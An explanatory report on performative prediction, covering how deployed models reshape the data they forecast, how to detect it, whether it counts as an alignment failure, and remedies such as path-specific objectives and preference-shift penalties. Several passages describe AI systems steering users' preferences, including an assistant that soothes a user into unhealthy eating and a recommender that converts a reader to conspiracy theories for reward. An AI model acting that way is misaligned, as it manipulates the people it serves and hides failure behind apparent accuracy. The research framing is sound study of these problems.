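In the recruitment example, the model fitted to the first year's records has an error of 0.240 on those records. Its error falls to 0.231 on the records that appear under the stable model, because the pass rates have moved away from 50%. The stable model's error on those same records is 0.230. A report that the system's error had fallen from 0.240 to 0.230 would be true, but more than four fifths of the improvement would come from changed outcomes.

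The frozen copy shows that the cases changed, but an analyst can attribute the change to the system only by assuming that nothing else caused it. The check can also miss a real effect. Suppose outcomes shift in proportion to predictions, with strength s, and are otherwise as random as before. A result from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then implies that the old model's squared error rises by s²d², where d is the typical gap between the predictions people used to see and the ones they see now. If bread forecasts affect sales with a strength of 0.2 and the new forecasts differ from the old by about 10 loaves, the squared error rises by 0.04 × 100 = 4. For a shop whose forecasts are typically off by 20 loaves, the increase from 400 to 404 would be too small to notice.

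### Separating outside change from the system's own

A hospital's patients may get older, which no model caused, while its triage software also changes which patients come in and when. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change in one formula. The data in period t are

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ,

where D(θ) is the distribution map, Pₜ is data that the model does not affect, and αₜ is the share of the total that comes from Pₜ. The outside data may change from one period to the next for any reason.

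Suppose half of the recruitment firm's new staff join departments where managers never see the scores, so α is 0.5. In the first year, 60 per cent of experienced recruits pass in every department. In the second year, the firm-wide rate is 61.5 per cent. The scores may have raised the rate to 63 per cent in the departments that use them, with no change elsewhere. But the firm-wide rate would also be 61.5 per cent if the scores had no effect and a new training course raised the rate to 63 per cent in the other departments.

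To tell them apart, the firm needs to know which recruits the scores could have affected and how results changed among the rest. It also needs to know α, the share of recruits the scores reached. Even if nothing outside had changed, a rise of 1.5 points would mean an effect of 3 points if the scores reached half of the recruits, but only 1.5 points if they reached all.

Two models in use at the same time offer another way. Subtracting one set of data from the other removes the outside part:

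Dₜ(θ₁) − Dₜ(θ₂) = (1 − αₜ) [D(θ₁) − D(θ₂)].

Lee and Zrnic use this idea in a training method that deploys two models on two halves of a population. Records may contain a similar split if a vendor upgraded some branches before others. The analyst must then assume that the two sets of branches were alike and faced the same outside conditions.

The formula also shows why the behaviour of successive models is a poor guide to the system's influence. The models can settle even when the system strongly influences its data, and they can keep changing when it has very little influence. Outside data multiply the factor that governs retraining by 1 − α. If half of a system's data come from outside, a factor of 1.5 falls to 0.75, and retraining that might otherwise move away from the stable model gets closer to it each round. But the stable model moves whenever the outside data change. In Lee and Zrnic's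 simulation of credit scoring, a larger outside share kept retraining closer to the stable model when the outside data stayed fixed, and further from it when they changed at random.

The formula assumes that outside events add to the system's effect without changing it. A recession could break that assumption. If the firm had fewer good assignments to hand out, managers might rely more on scores to ration them, and the recession and the system would jointly produce the effect.

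Fybish and Susnjak list a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which is designed to detect whether a model caused a shift in its data. It requires the system to misclassify some cases on purpose, so an organisation that cannot randomise cannot use it.

### A monitoring table

Few organisations will run all of these analyses every quarter, but most could keep a small table that shows when one is worth doing. The invented figures below are for a household appliance repair firm that uses a tool to forecast how long each job will take. The last column shows how the fourth quarter might have looked if the only change had been a better tool.

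| Invented figures | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q4 if the tool had improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, current model (minutes) | 30 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Forecast error, frozen first model (minutes) | 30 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Variance of job lengths (minutes squared) | 3,600 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Completed jobs outside the tool's categories | 15% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 15% |
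| Forecasts that dispatchers override | 20% | 15% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| Callers with a working appliance two weeks later | 82% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 85% |

The current model's error is 18 minutes in both versions of the fourth quarter, so the frozen model's error is needed to distinguish them. In the firm's actual records, the frozen model's error fell by 10 minutes although nobody had changed the model, so only 2 of the 12 minutes of improvement came from a better model. In the last column, all 12 minutes came from a better model.

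The frozen model's error fell because the jobs had become more alike. If the errors are root-mean-square errors, the model left 25% of the variance unexplained in both the first quarter (30²/3,600) and the fourth (20²/1,600), so it was no better at telling long jobs from short ones. Odd jobs had also nearly vanished, which suggests that the firm had stopped taking them.

The overrides row is the hardest to interpret, because overrides fall in both versions. Dispatchers may override less because the forecasts are better, because fewer awkward jobs come in, or because they have given up trying to correct the software. A reviewer could ask them about a sample of forecasts that turned out to be badly wrong and that nobody overrode.

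The last row comes from a telephone survey that the tool never uses. The survey has to include people the firm turned away. If it covered only completed jobs, the figure might have risen, since easy repairs are more likely to succeed. Here the figure fell by 9 points, so the move toward simpler jobs seems to have left more callers without a repair. If it had risen, the first five rows would still suggest drift toward the model, but the firm might want to keep the change.

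### False alarms

The same pattern can appear when the tool has had no effect. If the firm won a contract to maintain 2,000 flats with identical boilers, its jobs would become shorter and more alike, and every row of the table except perhaps the last would look like drift. Recalculating the table for only the customers the firm already had in the first quarter would show whether their jobs had changed. The reviewer should also ask why the firm wanted the contract. If managers pursued it because the tool handles standard boilers well, the change in customers is part of the tool's effect.

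A new rule can also remove difficult cases. If a law reserved gas repairs for specialist firms, many long jobs would disappear in the month it took effect, including at competitors without the tool. A sudden drop could also come from the tool, because an update can change its recommendations overnight, so the reviewer needs the dates of both the rule and any updates.

Sometimes only the labels have changed. If the vendor adds five new job categories, fewer jobs fall outside the categories even though the work is the same. Sorting a sample of recent jobs by the original categories would reveal this.

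Four quarters also contain each season only once. Heating repairs peak in winter, so the firm should compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, preferably from before it bought the tool.

Outside change can hide drift as well as imitate it. If the firm had dropped its awkward jobs in one town while expanding into another with older houses, the variance for the whole firm might not have changed. Separate tables for each town would show the loss.

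## Deciding whether the change is an alignment failure

The repair firm could tell from its records that its jobs had become simpler and that fewer callers ended up with a working appliance, but not what kind of failure this was. The kind of failure affects who has to fix it. An analyst might need to correct an assumption, the vendor to change what it rewards in training, or the managers to change how they use the tool.

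An *alignment failure* occurs when a system pursues or produces something its principals did not intend and would not endorse. The *principals* are the people whose wishes the system ought to serve, and they rarely all want the same thing. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, calls a system misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". At the bakery, the vendor wanted a low forecast error and got it. The staff may like the regular hours, but the owner may have lost money, and couples who want a wedding cake have to go elsewhere. Anyone deciding whether the change is an alignment failure therefore has to specify whose intentions they are judging it against.

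Even with the principals named, people disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Changing the task instead of predicting it

On one view, drift toward the model is a specification failure, meaning the developers wrote down the wrong goal. The bakery's vendor wanted a tool that predicted demand, but it measured the gap between forecasts and sales, which a bakery can close by changing its sales. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) appeals to the idea that a prediction should fit the world. If the world comes to fit the prediction instead, a low error no longer shows that the tool predicted demand well.

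A reviewer can apply this view without knowing how the system works internally. It also suggests that the vendor could remedy the problem by measuring error against the orders customers requested, including those the bakery turned down.

Some organisations buy a predictive system to change what it predicts. De Unánue and Sobrino describe software that scores police officers on their risk of being involved in a harmful incident. Its purpose is to get supervisors and officers to behave differently, so a correct prediction may mean that the programme has failed. Most specifications don't cover whether the system should change what it predicts, so the reviewer has to work out what the buyers would have said if asked.

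### Mistakes without a motive

Others would call much of this ordinary modelling error. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) describes an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The paper counts this assistant as mistaken but still aligned, and says the same of one that fails to foresee a harmful side effect.

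By this definition the airline's software is not misaligned. It has a false model of the customers, and it may be too simple to be "trying" to do anything. The distinction matters in practice because greater ability would fix an error like the airline's, but would help a system that had learned to steer people do so more effectively.

Christiano accepts that broader definitions are defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are less urgent and probably need different techniques. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but that does not mean people are trying to have as many children as possible. Similarly, a system may have an incentive without pursuing it.

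Whether a change meets the narrow definition does not show how much harm it does. A bakery that loses its best customers to an ordinary software error loses as much money as it would if the software had driven them away to earn a reward.

### A pattern that nobody aims for

A system and its users can also settle into a harmful pattern that neither is aiming for. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explored this in his October 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The story appeared on the forum LessWrong, where an index page, *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, lists more than a dozen later posts on related questions.

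The story is about a forecasting machine that its makers built to be as accurate as possible. Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, picks out four problems in it:

- The machine's forecasts influence events, so they can make themselves true.
- It may push the world toward whatever is easy to predict. The story's bleakest line is that "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome".
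- People who profit from beating the current forecast have the opposite incentive, to cause surprises.
- Part of the machine may learn to act strategically, giving up a little accuracy for some purpose of its own.

A pattern can form without a goal. Suppose a restaurant's software forecasts whether the dish of the day will be fish or stew, and the cook follows the forecast. Each quarter, the software forecasts fish as often as the cook served it the quarter before, starting at half the time. Stew forecasts always come true, but one fish forecast in ten fails because the market has no good fish and the cook makes stew instead. The share of fish served falls to 45 per cent, then 40.5, and after 22 quarters it is below 5 per cent. Forecast accuracy rises from 95 per cent to more than 99. The cook has nothing against fish and the software receives no reward for removing it, so a reviewer who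 examined either alone would find little wrong.

Much of the debate about the parable was about whether training would make a predictor seek self-fulfilling forecasts. As with other incentives to steer, that depends on whether training scores forecasts against old records or against what happens after people see them. Engineers could switch from one procedure to the other without noticing the difference, since both reward accuracy. But the fish disappears even though the restaurant's software learns only from past records.

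Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee honesty either. Under a *strictly proper scoring rule*, forecasters do best by reporting exactly the probability they believe, as long as the report does not affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can fail for every such rule once forecasts influence events. People may respond to forecasts in such a way that the best-scoring forecast does not match the result it produces, even if exactly one matching forecast exists. The recruitment firm's optimal model, for example, predicted a pass rate of 75 per cent and produced one of 67.5 per cent. For yes-or-no events, the paper constructs scoring rules that make the mismatch as small as the designer likes.

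An honest forecast can still be the wrong one to publish. Herbert Simon's proof, which Sempere quotes, shows that at least one election forecast that remains accurate after publication leaves the winner unchanged. Other forecasts may also remain accurate but cause the candidate who would otherwise have won to lose. Rewarding only accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to choose the first kind over the second.

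There is little evidence from real forecasting systems. Sempere found several cases of forecasts influencing events, but only one example of a push toward predictability: the spread of permanent surnames, which Scott also describes. Sempere asks readers for more examples.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

King and Mertens explain why organisations miss such patterns. They call it a *process mistake* to treat something as independent of your work when your work influences it. An analyst thinks she is forecasting, and a manager thinks he is planning around the forecast. Neither intends to cause the outcome. If asked to justify it, the analyst can reply that influencing events is not her job, and the manager that he relied on the forecast.

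Some management advice makes this worse. King and Mertens cite a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended separating the statisticians from the managers who use their results. Its example was an industrial company whose analysts forecast staffing needs and gave managers a simple screen showing what to do. The bakery's scheduling tool divides the work the same way.

To show why accuracy checks do not catch the problem, King and Mertens imagine three police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots. A software fault has made the forecasts essentially random. The first captain sends extra officers to the hotspots. If each officer records two offences per shift, an ordinary area with three officers reports six offences and a hotspot with five reports ten. The extra officers make the forecasts look right, so this captain gets no warning of the fault. The second captain keeps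 the number of officers in each area the same and only rotates who patrols the hotspots. She finds no extra crime there and starts asking questions. The third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and she also sees the forecasts fail.

She will probably trust the software more over time and rely on it more next month, even if nobody retrains it. If the analysts retrain it on her crime figures, the error also enters the next forecasts. She could check the results very carefully and still miss the error. A comparison with areas where nobody acted on the forecasts would reveal it, but police forces and companies often start using a system before arranging such a comparison.

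De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that an organisation cannot certify a system once and leave it alone, because an audit before deployment covers a single moment and the system keeps changing along with the organisation. They want stakeholders to keep revisiting the objectives as the system's effects appear. They also answer the objection that every evaluation goes out of date as soon as people act on the system. Their answer is to search for performatively stable models and to have people with the power to revise the objectives monitor the system continuously. The monitoring matters more, because a stable model can also be the worst one available.

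This institutional view is the best guide to who could have prevented the harm, but it is less useful for deciding what counts as harm. If all applied prediction changes what it predicts, we can't tell good deployments from bad ones by whether they caused change. Blaming the institution may also excuse a vendor that trained its model in a way that rewarded the change.

### Adapting for good reasons

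Organisations often adapt to useful tools, as towns did when they paved roads, painted lanes and put up signs for cars. Few people would call the paving a defect in the car. If a firm writes down its procedures so that an AI model can follow them, new employees can follow them too.

King and Mertens's distinction between forecasts and plans supports this view. If everyone involved knows that a forecast will come true because they intend to act on it, and they accept it for that reason, it is no longer really a forecast but a step in a plan. A bakery owner who compares the profits and decides to give up wedding cakes for a steadier trade has made a plan, and the result may be a better business that also happens to be easier to predict.

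The case for healthy adaptation is therefore strongest when people know what they are giving up. Roads also show how hard it can be to judge later whether an adaptation was healthy. Pedestrians lost space to traffic, and some towns grew so spread out that their residents could hardly manage without a car. Those residents may sincerely want more roads, but they want them partly because of the roads already there.

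### Approval that comes too late

Whether a change is an alignment failure depends partly on whether people endorse it, so it matters when they give that endorsement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health does this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She now approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her at the start.

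In the paper's second example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob does not want it, but it makes him want more, so each later exposure scores +100. The total over three rounds is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him.

The same arithmetic can apply to an organisation. Suppose the bakery's staff at first rate the loss of irregular orders at −20 a year, compared with having no tool. Once they are used to the quieter routine, they rate it at +10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. Five of them give these results:

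| Whose judgement counts | Verdict on dropping the orders | Main weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The staff as they were at the start | Reject | Fixes early views in place, even mistaken ones |
| The staff as they are in each year | Accept if the total covers four years or more | Rewards changing people early and collecting the approval later |
| The staff as they are at the end | Accept | Ignores everyone's earlier objections |
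| The staff as they would have become without the tool | Reject, if they would still have valued the orders | Rules out improvements that the tool helps people to see |
| Every view the staff could come to hold | Reject | May allow nothing except inaction |

The rule in the last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a system's behaviour π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_v(π) ≥ EU_v(π₀) for every view v that the person could come to hold,

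where π₀ is doing nothing and EU_v is the total expected reward as judged from view v. If the tool had only led the bakers to write down their recipes, and staff rated that at +2 beforehand and +5 afterwards, it would pass. The test is demanding, and "doing nothing" is hard to define for a bakery that needs some kind of rota. All eight rules either permitted influence that seems wrong or were too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues showed this with small invented cases, which is enough to prove that each rule can fail but not to show how often it would.

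They also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. The bakery's staff might have changed their minds because the tool's reports showed them, for the first time, what wedding cakes cost to make. Or everyone who enjoyed making the cakes might have left. The ratings would be −20 and +10 either way, so a reviewer has to look beyond them to find out why they changed.

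Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking people about their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but want to acquire the taste. The second person would welcome a recommender that helped, so Ashton and Franklin object to methods that penalise every departure from the way tastes would have developed naturally. They propose that a system should tell users how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance.

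Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might change them too, and they leave open how easily. A company can reduce this risk by recording, before it installs the system, which kinds of work staff would be willing to lose, what they would count as a good reason, and who they think should decide. If the system is already in place, old business plans and customer complaints may show what people used to want. The company could also ask staff at sites that never adopted the system, since it has had less chance to influence their views.

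### Four questions that separate the views

A reviewer can turn these disagreements into questions about a particular system.

**Did training, or selection among versions, reward the change?** This matters most to anyone who accepts Christiano's definition. They will call the change an error if nothing rewarded it, and the remedy is a better model. If training or selection did reward it, a better model could make matters worse.

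**Would the people affected have endorsed the change beforehand?** The reviewer should answer separately for each group of principals. Widespread prior consent is evidence that the change is healthy adaptation. If managers agreed and staff did not, the dispute is about who has the authority to decide, which no technical test can settle.

**Can the organisation undo it?** If it can't, a reviewer should demand less evidence before raising the alarm, though irreversibility alone doesn't turn a good change into a failure. Some irreversible decisions also destroy the evidence needed to judge them. King and Mertens describe doctors who use a neurological test to predict that a comatose patient will have a poor outcome, then withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Everyone involved understands what the prediction will lead to. But every such death matches the prediction, so the doctors may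 come to trust the test more, although the deaths don't show whether it was right.

**Does an independent measure of success improve?** The system's output must not be able to influence this measure. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and so marks the pupil's essays generously. The prediction then comes true even though the pupil's work is no better. The recruitment firm could have this problem if the managers who see the scores also carry out the first-year reviews. Someone who has not seen the scores should review a sample of the same recruits.

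The answer to the last of these questions can conflict with the answer about endorsement. If people wanted the change and it did not work, they made an ordinary bad decision. If profits rose but the staff would have refused the change, profit is probably a different principal's measure of success.

### Five cases

| Case | Did training reward the change? | Would those affected have endorsed it? | Can anyone undo it? | Independent measure |
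|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline seats | No | The airline, no; passengers who paid less, probably | Yes, quickly | Revenue fell |
| Simulated news feed | Partly | No real readers to ask | Perhaps not, if readers have left | None |
| Typed languages | No evidence | Many developers, probably | Easily in new projects, at a cost in old ones | Nobody has measured it |
| Résumé screening | No evidence | Employers, probably not | An employer can change its tool; applicants' habits may last | Nobody has measured it |
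| Block | No evidence | Its leaders, yes; its staff, unknown | With difficulty, once managers have left | Too early |

The airline's spiral is an alignment failure under the broad definition, with the airline as principal, because the software produced a loss the airline did not intend. Under Christiano's definition, it is an error instead. On the institutional view, someone should also have compared revenue with the forecasts. The label makes little practical difference here, since everyone would begin by correcting the false assumption about customers. At least from the airline's side, the spiral was not healthy adaptation.

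In the simulated news service, the readership and its interests shifted under every training method, and selecting versions for accuracy added to the shift. Someone who holds the narrow view would investigate only that added shift as possible misalignment, while someone who thinks the service's job was to predict clicks without altering them would object to the whole shift. The simulation did not measure whether readers were better off, so it cannot show whether the change was healthy adaptation.

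It is too early to judge the shift to typed languages, because nobody has shown that coding assistants caused the rise of TypeScript. If they did, the shift would most plausibly be healthy adaptation, since declared types help people check code whoever wrote it, and developers can see what they are choosing. But people who work in niche languages would have the most reason to object, and they have little say in what other teams pick. The advice to choose whatever AI supports best would also fit the self-fulfilling pattern.

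Résumé screening causes the sharpest disagreement. An employer uses the model to compare candidates, so the model's preference for its own prose is a specification failure even if no applicant ever adapts to it. On Christiano's view, the preference is a bias and therefore an error. Those who look for patterns without goals would point to the loop between applicants and employers, which nobody intends. On the institutional view, it is hard to hold anyone responsible, because no single employer controls how applicants write. A defender of healthy adaptation would have to show that the uniform prose does no harm. An employer could test this by having recruiters choose between candidates using either the original or the rewritten résumés, then checking which choices better predict job performance.

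Block's leaders announced that they wanted a company that a model could read, so greater legibility is not in itself a failure relative to their intentions. In King and Mertens' terms, it is a plan rather than a prediction. It could still be a failure for employees if the definition counts them as principals. It could also be a failure for the leaders if it had effects they did not want, such as staff neglecting work that leaves no record. Dorsey and Botha's essay will be useful for judging this because they wrote it before the results were known. If the company later decides it can do without the human judgement the essay calls for, a reviewer should ask what the company learned in the meantime and whether the people who would have disagreed still work there.

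## Preventing or reversing the change

The right remedy depends on how the drift arose. Researchers have tested most of the technical remedies only in simulation, and most of the organisational ones are sensible but untested proposals.

### Modelling what customers choose between

The spiralling airline assumed that demand for expensive tickets had a fixed value. Retraining could not help, because it only refined the estimate of a fixed value that doesn't exist. Talluri and van Ryzin's method instead treats the set of fares on sale as an input. For every set S that the airline might offer, the model gives the probability that the next customer buys each ticket or buys nothing.

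The algorithm works backwards from departure. An empty seat is worth nothing once the plane has left, which makes it possible to calculate what a seat is worth one period earlier, then one before that, and so on back to the first day of sales. If v is the value of keeping one more seat for later customers, the airline should offer the set with the highest

R(S) − v × Q(S),

where R(S) is the expected revenue from the next customer and Q(S) is the chance that this customer buys a ticket.

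In the earlier example, 70 per cent of customers would pay $400 but prefer to pay $200, and the rest will pay only $200. If the airline offers only the $400 fare, R is $280 and Q is 0.7. If it adds the $200 fare, everyone buys that, so R falls to $200 and Q rises to 1. Adding the cheap fare brings in less money and uses more seats, so the algorithm never offers it, however empty the plane. If only 40 per cent of customers would pay $400, R would be $160 and Q 0.4 with the $400 fare alone, and R would be $200 and Q 1 with both fares. Adding the cheap fare would then earn an extra $40 for an extra 0.6 of a seat, which is worthwhile only when a seat is worth less than about $67. Software that treated the two fares as independent would sell cheap tickets whenever a seat was worth less than $200.

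Estimating such a model is awkward because sales records leave out customers who bought nothing. Talluri and van Ryzin start with a guess about how often customers arrive and how they choose. For each period without a sale, they calculate the chance that a customer came but bought nothing. If customers arrive in half of all periods and a fifth of them buy nothing, that chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. They use these chances to improve the guess, then repeat the calculation until the guess stops changing.

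Some sales records fit many estimates of demand equally well. If an airline has only ever offered one ticket at one price, and sells it in 35 per cent of periods, it may be that customers arrive in half the periods and 70 per cent of them buy, or that they arrive in 70 per cent of periods and half of them buy. The method will return one of these many estimates without indicating that the others fit equally well.

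Talluri and van Ryzin simulated a flight with 185 seats and ten fares. When customers cared little about price, their method earned 12 per cent more than a standard rule that roughly allowed for customers trading up to higher fares, but it earned about the same when customers cared a lot. In the first case, their method filled 74 per cent of the seats and the standard rule filled 90 per cent, so an airline that rewards its managers for full planes might well reject their method.

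The simulated customers behaved as the model assumed, which makes this a weak test. Talluri himself later raised this objection in *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* (Talluri, Castejon and colleagues, 2009), which points out that a simulation cannot show whether its assumptions about customers are right, whereas real passengers are an "undisputable model of customer behavior". The paper describes a live trial at the airline Iberia. For nine months, competing algorithms controlled a set of flights in adjacent weeks, while staff managed control flights in the usual way, partly by hand.

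A richer model can also be wrong. Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, built a simulated hotel from 61,619 bookings. They compared a pricing system that waited up to two weeks to see which guests cancelled or changed their bookings with one that used a choice model to predict this at once. When demand or competition changed after training, the choice model raised revenue in five of ten scenarios, by up to 12.4 per cent, and lowered it in two. But when the simulated guests broke the model's structural assumptions, for instance by falling into two groups with different attitudes to price, revenue fell by between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent in all three tests. Shen and Jaillet advise companies to keep comparing the model's predictions with what guests do, and to return to the slower method if the gap exceeds a set limit. This advice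 is sound, but they did not test the limit.

### Collecting data that could prove the model wrong

Even a good model cannot correct itself if the organisation only does what the model recommends. A firm that rejects every applicant without a degree has to hire a few of them to find out whether they would succeed, and some may fail.

Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin (2022), in *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management*, explain how pricing systems get stuck. A system that always charges what currently looks like the best price may vary its prices so little that its estimates never reach the truth, however much data it collects. One established cure forbids any price too close to the average of past prices, and narrows the forbidden band as data accumulate. Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues instead choose prices to maximise

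expected revenue − η × (uncertainty about price sensitivity),

where uncertainty is relative to the estimate itself and η sets how much the airline will pay to learn.

They simulated flights with ten possible prices and scored each system on a scale where random pricing gets 0 and perfect knowledge of customers' price sensitivity gets 100. A conventional system scored 71, and the best value of η raised this to 78. Higher values improved the estimate further, but the airline lost money gaining knowledge it had no use for. The simulation assumed unlimited seats, a known rate of arrivals and a demand model of the correct form, so the gain on a real route could be quite different.

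The last of those assumptions matters most here. The sandwich shop with two wrong demand models may settle on a price of $2 and earn $110 a day, when $3 would earn $135. If it charges $3 one day in ten as an experiment and feeds the results to the same two models, the nine days at $2 outweigh the tenth and the shop still favours the pessimistic model. It would learn more by comparing its average takings at each price. Once it had switched to $3, continuing to charge $2 one day in ten would cost it $2.50 a day on average.

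Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove something similar for competing sellers whose models leave out each other's prices. If the sellers experiment less and less over time, their prices settle at levels that depend on chance. If they never cut back, prices reach the competitive level, but the sellers pay a permanent "exploration tax" in lost revenue. A seller whose model includes its rivals' prices avoids the tax. Repairing the model, where a company can, is therefore cheaper than experimenting indefinitely to compensate for its fault.

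The best field evidence that a little variety can correct a recommender came by accident from the Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign. The campaign apparently gave the recommender data on a user taste it had not detected.

### Penalising changes in what people want

When a system earns more by changing people, better data may only make it more effective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating the change before deployment and charging the system for it. (Micah Carroll also led the later work on Alice and her diet.) Their method has four steps:

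1. Train a model on past recommendations and choices, so that it learns how users' preferences tend to move.
2. Use it to simulate how preferences would move under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with *safe shifts*, meaning changes that the designers are prepared to trust.
4. Train the recommender again with a penalty for departing from them.

Carroll and colleagues use two rough standards for safe preferences. Under the first, preferences stay where they started. Under the second, they change as they would if recommendations were random, which stands in for having no recommender. To measure a departure from either standard, they calculate how much a user would have valued the chosen items with the safe preferences. The penalty is large if the items score well only with the preferences the recommender produced.

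The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 and 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender could therefore gain by shifting users' preferences towards those points. One recommender considered only the next choice, and another planned over the whole series of choices.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value with starting preferences | Value with preferences under random recommendations | Total |
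|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Whole series, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and removed most of the steering. The total rose, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it, so the rise shows that the training worked, not whether real users would be better off.

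In practice, a company would have to estimate users' preferences because it wouldn't know the true ones. When Carroll and colleagues used estimates, the ranking of the recommenders stayed the same, but the estimates overstated the score of the worst one. This recommender, which was unpenalised and trained on the estimated users, had an estimated total of 7.17 but a true total of 3.36. A reviewer could use estimated preferences to compare two recommenders, but should not take a good score as proof of safety.

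The method also needs varied past recommendations and an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It will penalise some welcome changes, such as someone discovering jazz, because the list of safe shifts is never complete. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that steering would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that this may not be true elsewhere.

The table also gives a reason for caution about Miller and colleagues' proposal to choose the model with the lowest performative risk. That criterion rewards a system for causing changes that lower its risk, much as planning over the whole series did here, so using it can lead to more steering.

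### Removing the reward along one route

Instead of penalising a change, designers can stop the system from gaining by it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. If a chain of arrows runs from the action through users' preferences to the reward, the system may have an incentive to control those preferences. The designers cut that chain when they calculate the reward. They score action a as

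U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is how preferences would have developed if the system had taken some default action ā.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on its way to an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the robot scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, so it can still respond to a change that it had no incentive to cause.

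The bakery vendor could apply the same idea by scoring both versions on the orders that bakeries receive when managers draw up their own rotas, with a large order in one week out of ten. Version B had an average error of 5 per cent, against 8.5 for version A, because its bakeries had stopped taking large orders. If B's forecasts, like A's, are off by 40 per cent in the weeks with a large order, its error becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 per cent, the same as A's.

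Getting the default right is hard. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that the designers trust, using a rule for how preferences normally develop, or freezing preferences at their starting point. They tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, changing only the scores that decided which learners to copy. Readers' interests drifted less, accuracy fell only slightly and training took at most 15 per cent longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later.

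Interests still drifted because simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects, so the method is safe only where undirected influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that such influence is harmless.

The designers also have to find every route. Farquhar and colleagues cut the one through readers' interests but left the one through readers' loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good, and the mix of readers kept shifting as before. At the bakery, a vendor might cut the route through the manager's decisions but overlook the one through customers, who stop asking once they have been turned away.

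Experiments also usually cannot measure how much a route contributes, except for effects one step ahead. Spare staff at the bakery make this week's service faster, which should count in the tool's favour, but they also affect which orders the manager accepts next month. A trial that varies the number of staff changes both effects together, and separating them requires a simulator or further assumptions. Sometimes the system is meant to work through the route. A school gives warnings to change its pupils' behaviour, so cutting that route would remove the reason for giving them.

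### Protecting work the system cannot read

If people are rearranging their own work, the most direct fix is to give them less reason to, because none of these changes to training will help. For example, Xu and colleagues more than halved a screening model's preference for its own prose, which also reduced what applicants could gain by copying that prose. Likewise, a team whose generated instruction file makes its coding agent slower and less reliable can delete the file.

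When the system cannot handle a case, the organisation needs another way to deal with it. The bakery could set aside some staff hours each week for orders outside the forecast and let one named person accept them. It would pay for idle time in quiet weeks. The arrangement would fail if head office also judged branches on how closely they followed the rota, since managers would then avoid using the hours. Recording what each exception earns would help, because otherwise the accounts would show only the cost of the idle time.

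The organisation should also judge the system by a measure that the system neither produces nor learns from, such as the repair firm's telephone survey. This costs little, but the measure can become unreliable. If dispatchers' bonuses start to depend on the survey, they will find ways to improve the answers, so somebody outside the team should choose whom to call.

Keeping some units outside the system costs more. Suppose the chain of 60 bakeries lets six draw up their own rotas, and the tool would have raised profit by $200 a week at each. The chain gives up $62,400 a year. Six branches are too few to measure a modest effect, as the earlier calculations for team trials showed. But they preserve a group of managers who can still plan without the tool, and a record of what customers ask for when nobody has discouraged them. The chain should pick the six at random and leave them alone. If it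 rotated branches in and out every few months, the tool would soon have changed them all.
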